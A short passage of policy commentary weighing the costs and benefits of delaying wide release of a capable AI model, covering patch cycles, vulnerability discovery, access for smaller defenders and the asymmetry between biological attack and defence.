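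The benefit of a delay depends on what defenders do with the time. A five-month lead is very useful to Mozilla, which can send a fix to most of its users within weeks, and much less useful to a hospital whose scanner gets one update a year. So far, defenders have used the extra months with Mythos Preview to find open-source flaws faster than maintainers can fix them. More money for reviewers and maintainers would therefore make any future delay more useful.

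Restrictions also hurt defenders. Small and medium-sized companies face AI-driven attacks too, but Axios notes that they can't count on access to the best American models. Early access for vetted defenders reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because somebody has to decide who qualifies.

The case for delay is strongest where a defence takes years to build. Puri observes that designing and releasing a biological weapon may be much easier than producing a vaccine and distributing it to a whole population, even if the defending government has far more compute than the attacker.
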